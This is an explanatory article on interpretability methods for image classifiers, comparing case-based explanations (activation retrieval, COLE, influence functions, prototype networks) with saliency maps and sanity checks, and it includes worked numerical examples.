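# Explaining neural network predictions by similar cases or by saliency maps and feature visualisations: level of abstraction and who can use them

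## Three ways to explain a neural network's prediction

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. Reading the weights gives a person almost no idea why a particular input produced a particular output, so researchers have developed separate methods of explanation. A saliency map is a heatmap over the input that marks the parts that most affected the prediction. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that strongly activates one component of the network. A case-based explanation shows past instances, usually training examples, that resemble the new input according to the network's internal measurements. It is much less clear which of these methods helps a person with no training in machine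 learning to understand a network or catch its mistakes.

### From pixels to a label

Most experiments on this question use image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. The input is the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and each of a series of hidden layers computes new numbers from those of the layer before. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about a classifier called GoogLeNet, pictures the numbers in a hidden layer as a cube. Two dimensions of the cube give the position in the image, and the third lists the detectors, which the network runs at every position. The number in each cell, called an activation, measures how strongly that detector responded at that position. A neuron is one cell of the cube, a channel is one detector across all positions, and "unit" can mean either.

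Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each unit detects. In GoogLeNet, the early layers respond to edges and the later ones to shapes and parts of objects. Several of the later channels detect floppy ears, and they differ in the droop and length of the ears they respond to. Some units respond to a mix of things. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article on the same network, shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

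The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of class *k*, with score *z*ₖ, is e^*z*ₖ divided by the sum of e^*z* over all the classes. Suppose a classifier has only three classes and gives a photograph the scores 4 for House Wren, 3 for Marsh Wren and 0 for Evening Grosbeak. Softmax returns 72%, 27% and 1%. The class with the highest probability becomes the label, and an app may show the 72% as its confidence. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the 72% only compares House Wren with the other two birds. The classifier would also label a photograph of a teapot as one of the three birds, possibly with a high probability.

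### A wren with the wrong name

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. When the researchers uploaded a photograph of a Marsh Wren, the app identified it as a House Wren. Experienced birders can make the same mistake, although the Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow that the House Wren lacks. The researchers had no access to Merlin's network, so they drew mock-ups of the explanations that such an app might offer. These mock-ups cannot show why Merlin erred, but they give a fair idea of what a user would see on the screen.

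With a saliency map, the user sees the same photograph with red patches over it, and a caption presents the red regions as evidence for House Wren. Many of the 20 users complained that such maps merely highlighted the bird. But one user with a strong background in both birds and AI noticed that the red patches on the wren map missed the areas that distinguish one wren species from another, and took this as the reason for the error.

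The mock-ups did not include feature visualisation, which fits this situation awkwardly because the image it generates for a unit is the same whichever photograph activated the unit. Somebody would have to pick a unit that responded strongly to the wren and then generate the image that activates it most, which might be a patch of barred brown texture with no bird in it. A layer can also have hundreds of channels, many of which will have contributed a little to the label.

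A case-based explanation shows House Wren photographs from the training data beside the user's own, captioned as the most similar. A birder who knows about the eyebrow can see that the birds in these photographs lack one. Other users see similar-looking small brown birds and may become more convinced of the wrong name. The user who had read the saliency map so well feared that examples would "open the door for user error" where species differ only slightly.

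Kim and colleagues also mocked up an intermediate form of explanation that draws boxes around parts of the user's photograph and pairs each with a similar part of a training photograph. Those matched parts are prototypes, which are examples, or parts of examples, learned or selected to represent a class.

### Where, what and which

A saliency map shows which parts of a photograph affected the network's output, but not what about those parts mattered. If the map marks the wren's head in red, the network could have used the bill, the colour of the crown or the outline of the skull.

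Feature visualisation instead shows what a unit in the network responds to, and this description applies to every input. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, these images help to show what a network detects, but not how it combines those detections into a label.

An explanation by similar cases shows which past instances the network treats as like the current one. In a medical example from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the explanation for calling a tumour malignant is that, inside the network, it closely resembles certain other tumours. Doctors argue in a similar way when they cite case studies to support a treatment. Here, similarity means that the activations are close under some chosen measure of distance, which need not match what a person would call similar. The row of photographs also doesn't show what makes the cases similar. The wrens might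 be neighbours because of their plumage, their pose or the reeds behind them.

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers can search a dataset for the images that activate it most. These images, called natural exemplars, are easy to confuse with case-based explanations, but they explain the unit rather than a decision. They need not share a class with one another or with any input that a user cares about. *Feature Visualization* includes a unit that appears to respond to dog fur, and one of its exemplars is a spoon whose colour and texture are close enough to fur to activate it.

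Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared natural exemplars with synthetic images as guides to single channels of GoogLeNet. According to them, earlier studies with human participants had all dealt with a network's final decisions. Explaining a channel is different from explaining a decision, so a finding that natural images explain channels well does not establish that similar cases help anyone judge a label, which would need a separate experiment.

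### Explanations made afterwards

In the wren example, the network first produces its label, and a separate procedure then computes the heatmap or fetches the similar photographs. The label would have been the same without that procedure. Explanations produced this way are called post-hoc. Lipton contrasts them with transparency, which concerns how a model works, whereas post-hoc methods address the looser question of what other information users can get from it. One of the Merlin users said that examples felt like "cheating interpretability" unless the app really did identify birds by grouping similar photographs. Some networks do build comparison with prototypes into the computation itself, but most of the methods in use do not.

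Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A birder would find a heatmap that highlighted the wren's eyebrow highly plausible, but the network might have relied on something else. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at the explanation, since anyone who already knew how the network reached its output would not need it. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some inputs, and the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given task.

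They also make an argument that applies to nearly every experiment with human participants. A system could explain a text classifier's outputs by highlighting random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon notice that highlighted punctuation makes no sense as an explanation and reject those outputs. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked. Better decisions are therefore evidence that an explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful.

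### Two kinds of expertise and four audiences

A person can know what a bird's eyebrow is without knowing that a heatmap marks influence on an output rather than the outline of an object, and vice versa. The first is knowledge of birds and the second is knowledge of machine learning. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to frameworks that place everyone on a single scale from novice to expert. They separate knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the data domain, and within each they distinguish formal theory, practice with tools and personal experience. Kim and colleagues similarly sorted the 20 users they recruited by background in AI and, separately, in birds. Two were highly experienced birders who knew little or nothing about AI.

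Subject knowledge matters a lot in the wren case because the task is hard for people. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) notes that deep networks clearly outperform untrained humans on a standard set of bird photographs, and that most people could not tell certain pairs of species apart. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues gave their 24 participants a guide to the names of bird parts with every task, so that they could say which part an explanation marked. Almost everyone is expert enough on dogs and cars to need no such help, so results from everyday objects may not carry over to wrens or tumours.

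Four audiences recur in the research. Developers build and repair the network, and would want to know whether the wren error is isolated or reflects a fault throughout the training data. Interpretability researchers study what a network has learned, often unit by unit. Subject specialists, such as ornithologists or radiologists, can judge the answer but may not know what an activation is. Lay people may lack both technical and subject knowledge, but *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) observes that people affected by a system still have a basic grasp of how the world works.

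Designers often don't say who their explanations are for. Suresh and colleagues argue that, as a result, many methods are most understandable to the people who build models. Some schemes for classifying users also omit lay people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), for example, divides users into domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. "End user" and "novice" are also imprecise terms. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues define the average end user as someone without machine-learning expertise, which could describe a cardiologist as well as a passer-by. "Lay participant" is a narrower term for someone whom the researchers did not select for knowledge of machine learning or of the subject.

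### What the experiments measure

In forward simulation, a participant gets an input and an explanation and predicts the network's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim described the task in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Responses are scored only against the network's output, so the correct response for the wren photograph is "House Wren", even from a birder who can see that it is a Marsh Wren. The task also works for a single unit. Borowski and colleagues showed participants images that strongly activate a channel and asked which of two new photographs would also strongly activate it, so chance accuracy is 50%.

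The weakness of forward simulation is that people can often predict a network's output without the explanation, by recognising what is in the picture. To prevent this, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used artificial line plots, about which nobody has intuitions. Their 200 participants practised on 20 plots with feedback and then predicted a simulated classifier's decisions on 20 more. The heatmaps overlapped the decisive stretch of the plot by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used, so a good score does not prove that a person has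 understood the rule.

Some researchers now use language models instead of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that a language model can also bypass the explanation.

Other experiments ask people to accept or reject a prediction, which is closer to what a Merlin user does, and here it matters whether the prediction is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Accepting "House Wren" when the bird is another species is over-reliance. How often people agree with a network doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. If the network is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts every prediction without checking will also be right nine times in ten. Most of the 22 studies it reviews used a sequential design, in which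 people can answer before and after seeing the advice, so that researchers can see what the advice changed. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices.

Stated preferences are easier to collect. Jeyakumar and colleagues showed people an input, the predicted class and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. This measures what people like, and they may well prefer an explanation that makes a wrong prediction look right.

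Trust is an attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. It does not always match behaviour, since people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust. Greater trust is desirable only when the network is trustworthy. People's ratings of their own understanding can also mislead. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, these ratings tracked participants' actual accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, which users of a real network cannot check.

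## How similar cases are found

Researchers used similar cases to explain a computer's answers long before image classifiers worked well. The practice comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by looking up the solution to an old one. *When Collective Knowledge Meets Crowd Knowledge in a Smart City* credits the approach to Roger Schank and his students and lists several systems from the early 1980s, such as Janet Kolodner's CYRUS. The computer maker Compaq later used a case-based system to support its help desk.

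*Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, by Gates and Leake, lists the steps of case-based reasoning as retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. For a printer that smears ink, a help-desk program would retrieve the most similar past fault, reuse the repair that worked then, revise it if the printer is a different model, and retain the result for next time. The program can justify its advice by showing the technician the earlier fault. Case-based explanation of a neural network needs only the retrieval step, because the network has already produced the answer.

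### Twin systems

In 1999 Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed using cases to explain programs that do not reason from cases. Their example was a small neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) says the method compared the network's hidden-layer activations for a new patient with those for each patient in the training data, then returned the patients with the closest activations as the explanation. Caruana's group did not report any trial with users.

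Around the same time, Shin and Park published a different version, which compares cases by their original features and uses the network only to work out how much each feature should count. One measure they used, sensitivity, is the average change in the network's predictions when a feature is set to zero throughout the training data. If removing the location changes predicted house prices far more than removing the number of bathrooms does, the search will favour houses in the same area.

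These weights are the same for every case, although the number of bathrooms may matter more for some houses than for others. In 2005 Nugent and Cunningham, in Dublin, calculated separate weights for each new case. They altered the case slightly in many ways, recorded the network's output each time and fitted a linear formula to the results. The Dublin group also doubted that the nearest case is always the best one to show. If a network predicts that a drinker is over the legal alcohol limit, the nearest past case may be someone who drank the same amount, but a case where someone drank less and was still over the limit would support the prediction more strongly.

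Keane and Kenny found that these groups were often unaware of one another's work. They checked 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full and identified 34, describing 21 systems, that paired a network with a case-based reasoner for explanation. In these pairs, which they called twin systems, the network makes the predictions and the case-based reasoner explains them, using the same dataset and some information about what the network has learned. Their definition excludes the many hybrids in which the network prepares the features and the case-based part makes the prediction. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped people to interpret a model.

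The method also works when the network predicts a number rather than a label. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that tells a farmer to expect 23 tons of grass next week. The explanation cites a week two years earlier when the weather and fertiliser use were similar and the farm produced 22.5 tons. The farmer can compare the two weeks without knowing anything about neural networks.

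### Retrieval, step by step

After an image classifier has been trained, a program runs every training photograph through the network once and stores the activations of one late layer, along with the photograph and its label. When a user submits a new photograph, the program compares its activations in the same layer with all the stored ones and displays the few training photographs whose activations are closest.

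Comparing the photographs' activations in a late layer is better than comparing their pixels, because the network uses those activations to compute the label. Poché and Hervier point out in their survey of explanation by training examples that distances between inputs describe the data and reveal little about the network. Two photographs of the same wren against different skies differ in most of their pixels. Jeyakumar and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, the last one that runs its detectors across positions in the image, and released their retrieval program as a free library called ExMatchina.

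They measured closeness by cosine similarity. For a query with activations *q* and a training case with activations *t*, the formula is

cos(*q*, *t*) = (*q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂ + …) / (√(*q*₁² + *q*₂² + …) × √(*t*₁² + *t*₂² + …))

The top of the fraction is large when the same units are active in both photographs. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the activations' overall strength. When no activation is negative, as in many networks, the result lies between 0 and 1.

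Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the new photograph has activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), and two training photographs have (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). For the first training photograph, the top of the fraction is 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94. The two square roots are about 0.990 and 0.964, so the similarity is 0.94 / 0.955, or about 0.985. For the second, the top is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.30, and the similarity is about 0.318. The program therefore ranks the first training photograph above the second.

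A different measure can produce a different ranking. Suppose a third training photograph has activations (0.45, 0.05, 0.2), exactly half those of the query. Its cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, because cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of the activations, so it ranks above the first photograph. Under straight-line distance, which Caruana's group used, the first photograph ranks higher again because it is 0.17 away from the query and the third is 0.49 away. The user's screen would not show which measure the designer had chosen. Poché and Hervier conclude that it remains unclear whether any one way of measuring similarity is better than the others.

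The program also returns its top few photographs even when they match poorly, so a photograph of a teapot would still bring up birds. Users who see only the ranking can't tell how poor the match is, and a raw score of 0.6 means little to someone who doesn't know what scores are usual for that network.

### Weighting activations by the label

A late layer feeds every class, so some of its activations have little to do with the label the user wants explained. A unit that responds to reeds may be strongly active in a photograph of a wren but barely affect the score for House Wren. A program that compares raw activations counts this unit fully, and may retrieve other birds just because they are standing in reeds.

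Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, proposed comparing contributions instead. In the simplest kind of network, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the late-layer activations plus a constant. Each unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight for the predicted class, so the contributions and the constant add up to the score. Their method, COLE (contributions oriented local explanations), calculates the contributions for the query and every training case, then finds the training cases whose contributions are closest to the query's.

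The weights can reverse a ranking. For example, in a layer with two units, a query might have activations (1, 1) and two training cases might have (0.2, 1) and (1, 0), with the network assigning all three the same class. On raw activations, the first case has a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the query and the second has 0.71, so the program shows the first. If the weights for the class are 2 and 0.1, the query's contributions are (2, 0.1) and those of the cases are (0.4, 0.1) and (2, 0). The similarities become 0.981 and 0.999, so the program shows the second case. That case lacks the second unit's feature, but the feature added only 0.1 to the query's score of 2.1.

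Many networks have further layers between the stored activations and the scores, so no single weight connects a unit to a class. For these networks, Kenny and Keane used DeepLIFT, a saliency-map technique that estimates contributions to the output by working back through the layers. They stopped at the late layer instead of continuing to the pixels. The quality of the retrieved cases therefore depends on how accurate the estimated contributions are, and Poché and Hervier note that other researchers have questioned whether such estimates capture what happens inside a network.

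Kenny and Keane tested the method by checking how often the label of the nearest training case matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as ships and dogs, the two matched 81% of the time with raw activations and 99.7% of the time with contributions. With features from a much larger network, trained beforehand on other photographs, the figures were 70% and 98%. So a program that retrieves cases by raw activations can quite often show a user a case whose label differs from the prediction it is meant to explain.

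The figures for COLE somewhat overstate its performance. Before the test, Kenny and Keane removed the training photographs the network had misclassified. Agreement was lower with those photographs left in, although the ranking of the methods hardly changed. COLE also calculates each training photograph's contributions for the class the network predicted for it, so the numbers being compared already contain information about the predicted class. High agreement shows that the neighbours are consistent with the label, but not that they reveal why the network chose it.

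Consistency with the label can be a drawback for someone checking a prediction. When Merlin mistook a Marsh Wren for a House Wren, a search by raw activations in a similar network might have found a Marsh Wren among the neighbours, hinting to the user that the prediction was wrong. A search by contributions would probably have returned only House Wrens. The user may then have to look for hints in the pictures themselves. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the three nearest training cases were zeros that looked like sixes, so anyone who can read digits can see what went wrong.

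A program can also look for the closest case with a different label, called the nearest unlike neighbour. For a handwritten 4, Kenny and Keane's program found a 9, which draws attention to the gap at the top of the 4. In the wren example, this case might be a Marsh Wren, shown beside the House Wrens so that the user can compare eyebrows. Poché and Hervier caution that good cases of this kind are hard to find, since a dataset may contain nothing just across the boundary between labels.

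Finding similar cases takes little computing power on a small scale. Preparing the contributions for all of CIFAR-10 took Kenny and Keane under two hours on a laptop. Each new photograph then took less than 30 seconds to prepare, and the search took less than a twentieth of a second. Comparing a query with every stored case is slow for very large datasets, so designers use faster search methods for those.

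### Cases that resemble the input and cases that changed the prediction

Retrieval finds training cases that the finished network represents in a similar way to the new case. It does not show what would have happened if those cases had been missing from the training data. A user who sees three House Wrens beside a prediction may well conclude, without support from the retrieval, that the network predicted "House Wren" because it had learned from those three photographs.

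Influence functions address that other question. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Their method starts from the loss, *L*, a number that measures how wrong a network is on one example. Training looks for weights, written θ̂, that make the average loss small. The influence of a training example *z* on the loss for a new example *z*′ is

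*I*(*z*, *z*′) = −∇*L*(*z*′, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

Each ∇*L* is a gradient, a list of how the loss on that example would respond to a small change in each weight. *H* is a matrix describing the curvature of the average training loss, or how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The result, *I*, estimates how the loss on the new example would change if training had given *z* slightly more importance. If *I* is negative, more emphasis on *z* would have lowered that loss. Deleting *z* from a training set of *n* examples changes the loss on the new example by about −*I*/*n*.

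The gradient for a training example depends on how wrong the network still is about it, so an example can closely resemble the query but have little influence. In a simple classifier with two classes, the gradient is proportional to the example's activations multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose that the query (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and the first two training photographs all have the same correct label. The classifier gives that label a probability of 99% for the close match, (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), but only 40% for the poor match, (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). If curvature is ignored, influence is proportional to 1 − *p* times the numerator of the cosine similarity. This is 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.0094 for the close match and 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 for the poor match, so the poor match has about 19 times the influence.

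The classifier already labelled the close match correctly, so that photograph had little remaining effect on the weights. Curvature can make the two rankings differ further. If the training data contain hundreds of near-identical photographs of House Wrens, deleting one changes almost nothing, because the others keep the weights about the same. Koh and Liang studied a network that told dogs from fish and found that a training photograph of a dog had helped it classify a fish correctly.

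The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the average loss is lowest and curves upwards in every direction. Large networks meet that condition only roughly, and *H* is too big to compute in full, so their scores are approximations. Influence is most useful to a developer who suspects that mislabelled photographs caused an error, since those photographs may look nothing like the one the network got wrong. A lay user would probably be more confused than helped by seeing a photograph of a dog as the explanation for a prediction about a fish.

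### Networks that compare in order to classify

The retrieval methods above do not affect the label, but some classifiers compute the label by comparing the input with stored cases. The oldest is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the *k* stored cases closest to a new one and gives it the most common label among them. If *k* is 5 and four of the five closest birds are House Wrens, the label is House Wren. The five cases and their labels determine the answer, so showing all five accurately explains the last step.

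A person may not be able to see why those five cases were the closest. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) observes that the neighbours help to explain a prediction only when each case has few enough features to compare by eye. A nearest-neighbour classifier that runs on a network's activations uses hundreds of unnamed features.

ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares parts of images rather than whole ones. Its prototypes are small regions, or patches, of training photographs. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, set out the calculation. The early part of the network turns a photograph into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. The network measures the distance *d* between every patch and every prototype and converts it into a similarity score,

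similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)),

where ε is a very small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a distance of 2 scores 0.22. For each prototype, the network keeps only the best score found anywhere in the photograph. It then multiplies these scores by a table of weights and adds them up for each class, and the class with the highest total becomes the label.

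Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, work through an invented example with two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes. The table below gives each prototype's best score in one photograph and its weight for each class.

| Prototype | Score in the photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
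| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The total for emperor is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the total for royal is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the label is royal penguin. If the display has room for one prototype, it shows the royal's beak, which has the highest score, beside the matching part of the photograph.

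This explanation is more closely connected to the prediction than retrieved neighbours are. The beak's score of 8 supplied 80 of the 115 points in the network's total, so changing that score would change the total. With post-hoc retrieval, however, a designer can switch from cosine similarity to straight-line distance and show the user different photographs without changing any prediction.

Newer networks use whole images in a similar way. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, store a random selection of training images with their labels. Their network compares a new image with all of them, gives each an attention weight based on its similarity, and repeats the comparison several times with the updated result. It then computes the label from the stored labels using these weights, so the new image affects the label only through the weights. The display shows the few stored images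 with the largest weights. Other designs match patches of the new image directly with patches of retrieved training images.

### How many prototypes a label depends on

The penguin's label depends on more than the beak's score. Soria, Chihani and colleagues describe a second photograph in which the royal's beak again scores 8, but the emperor's beak scores 6 and the neck patch scores 7. The totals are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the label changes to emperor penguin. A display limited to one prototype would still show the royal's beak with a score of 8. It would give the same explanation for two photographs with different labels, even though the score is correct for both.

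An abductive latent explanation is a set of statements about the network's internal numbers ("latent") rather than pixels. The statements are sufficient for the prediction ("abductive"), so any image for which they hold must receive the same label. One way to build such an explanation is to list prototypes from the highest score down. Each addition limits the scores of the rest, because a prototype that is not on the list cannot score higher than the lowest one that is. The list is complete when no combination of scores within those limits could change the label.

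Two prototypes are enough to guarantee the first penguin's label. If the explanation lists only the royal's beak, the other four prototypes could each score anything from 0 to 8, and the emperor could still win. The neck patch is added next. It scored 3, so the remaining three must score between 0 and 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor's beak and the black back both score 3 and the crests score 0. The emperor then gets 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal gets 15 + 80 = 95, so the royal still wins. The second photograph no longer fits the explanation, because its neck patch scored 7.

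The neck patch is evidence for the emperor penguin. It belongs in the explanation of a royal penguin only because its low score rules out higher scores elsewhere. A lay reader would need someone to explain this, because people normally expect an example to support the answer it accompanies.

A second way to build these explanations uses the distances between prototypes. If a patch lies at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype lies at distance 5 from another prototype, the patch must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from that other prototype. One comparison can therefore narrow the range of possible scores for many prototypes that the network has not yet reported.

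The lists for real networks are far longer than in the penguin example. Soria, Grastien and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, and it identified the species correctly 84% of the time. When they added prototypes in order of score, they needed an average of 314 to guarantee a label, with a standard deviation of 218. The averages were 199 for flower photographs and 99 for cats and dogs. Using the distances between prototypes did not shorten the lists for birds, which then averaged 1,950 statements about individual patches and took several minutes to compute instead of about a second.

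ProtoPNet's designers recommended showing a fixed number of prototypes, in practice the number associated with each class. A list that short is readable but usually leaves open the possibility of a different label, while 314 pairs of bird parts are too many to look through to check one identification. The problem lies more in ProtoPNet's table of weights than in prototypes in general. Each of its prototypes has some effect on every class, so many weak matches can add up. A later network, PIP-Net, allows no negative weights and pushes most of the others to zero. On the same birds, it needed an average of only 18 prototypes and was nearly as accurate. The standard deviation was 38, which suggests that a few photographs still required very long lists.

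Even a complete list covers only the steps from the prototypes' scores to the label, not why the network gave a patch its numbers. Those numbers can depend on pixels well outside the box that the user sees, because units in late layers draw on large areas of the image. Soria, Chihani and colleagues also added names such as "royal's beak" to make their example easier to follow. A real network provides no such names, so a user sees two cropped pictures and has to guess what they have in common.

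The patches that a model matches sometimes look very different to people. Kim and Ha report that patch prototypes work reasonably well for birds, which have the same parts in every photograph, but often match poorly in CIFAR-10, where the objects vary much more. The score of a poor match still counts towards the label, so the display can accurately reflect the model's calculation and still make no sense to the reader.

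## How saliency maps and feature visualisations are made, and when they mislead

Saliency maps and feature visualisations both depend on gradients that measure how a class score or an activation responds to small changes in the pixels. Influence functions use gradients with respect to the weights instead. A program can display the pixel gradient over a photograph as a saliency map, or follow it step by step to build a feature visualisation, a new image that strongly activates a unit.

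### Gradient saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with the simplest kind of classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight is then its importance. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but it behaves almost like one for very small changes to a single photograph, and the gradient supplies the weights. For a photograph *I* and a class score *S*, the saliency of the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is

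*M*ᵢⱼ = max |∂*S* / ∂*I*ᵢⱼ|

where the maximum is over the pixel's red, green and blue values. If the gradients for the three colours are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, the saliency is 0.05. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every pixel.

The map marks the places where a slight change would alter the score most, which are not always the places that contain the evidence. Suppose that more barring on a wren's tail raises the House Wren score up to a certain point and has no effect beyond it. In a photograph with heavy barring, the gradient at the tail is close to zero, although painting out the tail would lower the score a lot. The formula also takes the absolute value of the gradient, so a pixel that would raise the score if brightened looks the same as one that would lower it.

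### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with the channels of a late layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its units respond to complex things such as parts of objects but still have positions in the image. For each channel *k*, the program averages the gradient of the class score *y* over all the positions in the channel's grid of activations, *A*ₖ. This average, αₖ, is the channel's weight. The program then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

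map = max(0, α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + …)

For example, a layer might have two channels, each a two-by-two grid. The gradients of the House Wren score for the first channel are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.5. Those for the second are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, which average −0.2.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
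| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.8 | 0 |

Stretching this over the photograph gives a strong red patch in the top left, a faint one in the top right and nothing below. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative totals because they want only the regions that support the class, and the negative ones probably belong to other classes. Someone checking the label might want to see those regions. The bottom right counted against House Wren, but on the map it looks the same as a region that had no effect. If the bird was really a Marsh Wren, the evidence for the correct name could be there.

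If the class score is a weighted sum of each channel's average activation, the weighted sums in the table split the score exactly among positions, apart from any constant. If there are further layers in between, the split is only approximate, as it is for COLE. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and a wren's eyebrow may be smaller than one cell.

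### Tests on randomised networks

A saliency map can look reasonable without depending on anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues designed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The new network reached over 95% accuracy on those images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new ones. A method passes if its maps change substantially, since a map that stays the same cannot explain what the network learned.

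The table lists the main methods and their results, mostly for a large photograph classifier and small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient of the score at each pixel | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of late-layer channels | Pass |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Mixed |
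| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Mixed |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop map times Grad-CAM map | Fail |

Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. A user who sees a bird outlined in red may take the outline as evidence that the network recognised the bird, even though an edge detector would have drawn a similar one.

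Results for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, a bird's shape was still visible, and the sizes of the maps' values remained correlated with those from before randomisation. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the photograph remains visible in the map even when the gradients are random. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that other researchers have since concluded that Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test if the signs are kept.

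### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine the result of a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. Their maps will then look alike even if the method is sound. To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso from one group and a baboon from another, and trained a network to label only the object from the first group. In the examples shown, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. So Guided Backprop can pass the test when the task is suitable. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

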